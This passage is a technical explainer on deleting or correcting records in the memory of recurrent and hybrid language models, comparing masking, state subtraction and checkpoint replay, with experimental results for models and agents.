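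The recurrent layers still matter for detection. After masking hid the record from attention, subtracting the transported difference from the recurrent tables removed most of the remaining signal, so those tables must have held much of that signal.

Editing the recurrent tables leaves several other stores unchanged:

- the attention entries for the record itself
- the attention entries for later tokens, which the model computed after reading the record
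- the short buffers of recent vectors for the convolution in Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and Kimi Linear, or for the blending of neighbouring tokens in RWKV-7

Masking covers only the record's own attention entries. According to *KVEraser* (2026), a study of erasing text from a transformer's cache, the deleted text affects all later entries, so exact erasure requires reprocessing everything after it. *Forgetting Without Restarting* tested AI agents built on transformers by cutting only the deleted item's entries from the cache. The agents still revealed the item in 13%, 63% and 93% of episodes on three test sets. They had already used it in answers, summaries or plans. Ramesh's neutral text never refers to the record, which probably explains why masking worked so much better there.

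Software can also report a deletion that hasn't happened in the recurrent layers. By November 2025, an update to the memory code in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, let hybrid models drop a stretch from the middle of their context. The program reports success even though the recurrent state doesn't change, and the developers' note says that this doesn't address the removal of sensitive data.

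Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 have no attention cache, but subtracting the transported difference from their states overcorrected. At the longest distance tested, the edit reduced the deleted value's median advantage from 0.55 to −0.23 nats in Mamba-2 and from 0.79 to −0.30 in RWKV-7. The models then assigned the value a lower probability than if they had never read it, which a tester could also notice. At that distance the buffers held only the last few tokens of the later text, so the overshoot more likely came from forcing left in the state tables. Ramesh did not test the buffers and state tables separately.

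### Checkpoint replay

Replay avoids all of these leftovers by rebuilding every store together. It works as follows.

1. While the model reads, save its recurrent states and buffers at chosen points, and note the length of the attention caches at each one.
2. When someone asks to delete a record, load the latest checkpoint from before it and cut the attention caches back to the matching length.
3. Read any text between the checkpoint and the record again.
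4. Skip the record, or read a corrected version in its place.
5. Read the rest of the text as it stands, saving new checkpoints along the way.
6. Delete the old checkpoints from after the record, because they still carry its influence.

Ramesh doesn't list the last step, but it follows from the method. The result is exact because loading a saved state is equivalent to reading the text that produced it. Nobody has to find the record's keys, estimate how far it has faded, or work out what it changed in the higher layers.

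Ramesh compared replay with a separate run that never read the record in 80 contexts, the 40 from the main test and the 40 used to set the threshold. Each comparison covered 94 arrays of recurrent states, convolution buffers and attention entries, along with the cache lengths and the scores of all possible next tokens. Every difference was exactly zero. Replay also matched in all 64 runs on Qwen3.5-4B. The algebra guarantees a match if the computation is deterministic, so these tests mainly check for software errors, such as failing to restore a buffer. Both runs split the text into the same chunks, and different chunks might produce small rounding differences.

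The rereading time depends on how much text follows the deleted record. In a context of 128 records, rereading took no time when the deleted record was the newest and 6.70 seconds when it was the oldest, nearly as long as the 6.77 seconds for reading everything from the start. The average over nine positions was 3.49 seconds. Saving fewer checkpoints adds little to this time.

| Checkpoint saved | Storage | Average replay time |
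|---|---|---|
| Before every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
| Every 16th record | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s (estimated) |
| Every 32nd record | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 s (estimated) |
| Only before the oldest record | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s (estimated) |

With a checkpoint every 16 records, the program rereads an extra 7.5 records on average, about 6% of the context. Nearly all the remaining time goes to the text after the record, and adding checkpoints doesn't reduce that time.

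According to PyTorch, the serving program SGLang also saves checkpoints so that requests can share earlier text. An operator could use them for deletion too. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* puts checkpoints where future requests are likely to diverge, but for deletion it would make more sense to save one just before anything a user might withdraw, such as a pasted password, or anything that might turn out to be malicious, such as a web page.

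The most recent tokens can be rolled back with less computation. Liou and colleagues designed a method for this in speculative decoding, where a small model proposes several tokens and the main model accepts some and rejects the rest. Their program keeps an older copy of the state and a list of the keys, values and decay factors of up to 16 accepted tokens, which it adds to the state only when the list is full. It can therefore drop rejected tokens before they enter the state. The undo is exact because no accepted tokens come after the rejected ones. Dropping an entry from the middle of the list would be forcing again, because the model computed the later entries with that entry present.

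Xu's approximate method for game characters saves time by leaving the recurrent state uncorrected. On a laptop, eight revisions of a context of about 12,000 tokens took 3.5 seconds in total, against an estimated 82 seconds for rebuilding the context each time. Replaying from a checkpoint would usually take between these two times, depending on how old the revised records are.

### Correcting a record and deleting several in turn

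A correction has to remove the old value and install the new one. In one of Ramesh's examples, a patient's statement about her mother's health contained "breast cancer" instead of "benign breast lump". Masking the statement removed the old answer, but the model then output that the patient hadn't mentioned her mother's health. Replaying 55 tokens with the corrected statement took 0.16 seconds, and the model gave the new answer.

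Ramesh repeated this in twelve synthetic contexts with four records each. The model gave all twelve old values before the correction. Afterwards it gave all twelve new values and none of the old ones, and its state matched that of a model that had read the corrected record from the start. It answered 35 of 36 questions about the other records exactly, and the remaining answer contained the right value along with other text. Since the states were identical, the replay can't have caused the extra text. With only twelve contexts, the 95% interval for the success rate on the new values runs from 76% to 100%.

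Replay also works for several edits in a row. Ramesh arranged the same twelve targets into six pairs, deleted both records of each pair in both orders, and added a new record between the two deletions. All 36 intermediate and final states matched those of a model that had read only the surviving records, and the order made no difference.

Subtraction would have more trouble with a sequence like this, because the program saves the difference for record B while record A is still in the model's memory. If someone then deletes A, the saved difference no longer describes what B would have added to a state without A. Replay leaves an ordinary state that the model produced by reading a text, so the next deletion starts without accumulated error.

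### When later messages repeat the record

Replay leaves later messages unchanged, so a summary that repeats a deleted password puts the password back into the state. The comparison run omits the original message but includes the same summary, so the rebuilt state can match the comparison state exactly while the model still gives the password.

Copies of a piece of information often remain in later text after the original is gone. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, told a model that the user lived in Paris and gave it only the last five messages each time it replied. After the original message had dropped out of view, a later reply still revealed the location because an earlier reply had carried it forward. Google's Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but Ohrimenko could still find the information in replies that depended on the deleted prompt. *Forget the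 Lineage* (2026), which studies agents that write memories from conversations, reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets exactly into derived memories.

Ohrimenko's solution records which earlier messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply, and deletes every reply that depends on the deleted message, directly or through other replies. The system also includes only relevant messages in the context, so that fewer replies depend on each message. In a recurrent model, every message affects every later reply through the state, so applying the deletion rule strictly would delete everything the model wrote after the deleted message.

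Strict rules can cause large losses elsewhere too. In one typical setting in *Forget the Lineage*, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns erased 74.8% of the memories derived from them. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving material restored answer quality.

### Replay for agents

*Forgetting Without Restarting*, a September 2026 proposal, also rewrites what came after the deleted item. It keeps everything from before the item entered the session and processes the later steps again. It reuses fixed material, such as tool results, as recorded, but leaves out the deleted item. The model regenerates its own answers, summaries and plans where they depended on the item. Tools with outside effects run in simulation so that an agent doesn't send the same email twice.

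If a session has $T$ steps and the item arrived at step $\tau$, this takes $T-\tau+1$ steps. The paper proves that no exact method limited to reading stored material and running the agent forward can use fewer in the worst case. The proof doesn't consider direct calculations on the state, so it doesn't rule them out.

The researchers ran 280 episodes from three test sets with the transformer Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent revealed the deleted item when asked to do a task where the item would be useful.

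| Method | LongMemEval (facts about a user) | ToolSandbox (identifiers from tools) | AgentDojo (office and banking tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Delete the saved memory | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38% | 72% | 0% |
| Remove the original text only | 84% | 94% | 39% |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Telling the agent to forget scored well on AgentDojo only because the task never required the item. Under six probes, including a question about what it had been told to forget, the agent revealed the item in every episode tested, 30 from each set. After replay, the same probes recovered nothing.

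Another experiment resembles Ramesh's detection test, but measures what the agent does instead of its probabilities. The agent chose between two similar providers after the user had withdrawn a preference against one of them. An agent that had never seen the preference avoided that provider 32% of the time. After the saved memory was gone, or after an instruction to forget, the agent avoided it 100% of the time and never mentioned why. Removing only the original text lowered this to 80%, and replay returned it to the baseline of 32%.

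These results support replay as a standard for forgetting, but they come from transformers, which can return to an earlier point without saved states. The method also assumes that the user's later messages would have been the same without the deleted item, which is often untrue in conversation. It saves work over a reset that reuses cached earlier text only if it is known which later steps were independent of the item. The researchers supplied this information, and when no later steps were independent, replay saved no work.

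### Is replay an edit?

In replay, the program discards the current state, loads an older one and has the model read again from there. This is state injection followed by ordinary reading, with no edits inside a state. It doesn't require knowing where or how the model stores a fact, and it works equally well for Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet or a hybrid. However, it doesn't make the recurrent state itself easier to correct.

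Replay still gives the most precise result of any available correction. It can change one date and keep the rest of the conversation, which no direct edit to a pretrained model's state has done reliably. It also changes how the model processes the later text, which is right for a deletion because the deleted record may have influenced the original processing.

Replay takes longer as the conversation grows. At the 1.32 milliseconds per token that Ramesh measured on a desktop computer, removing something from the start of a 100,000-token conversation would take more than two minutes. An operator could mask the record's attention entries immediately, so that the model stops repeating the record in most cases, and run the replay in the background.

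Replay also requires the original text. A service that deletes its transcripts for privacy and keeps only the recurrent state can't replay them with one record left out. It would have to either edit the state directly, which introduces errors, or discard the whole memory.
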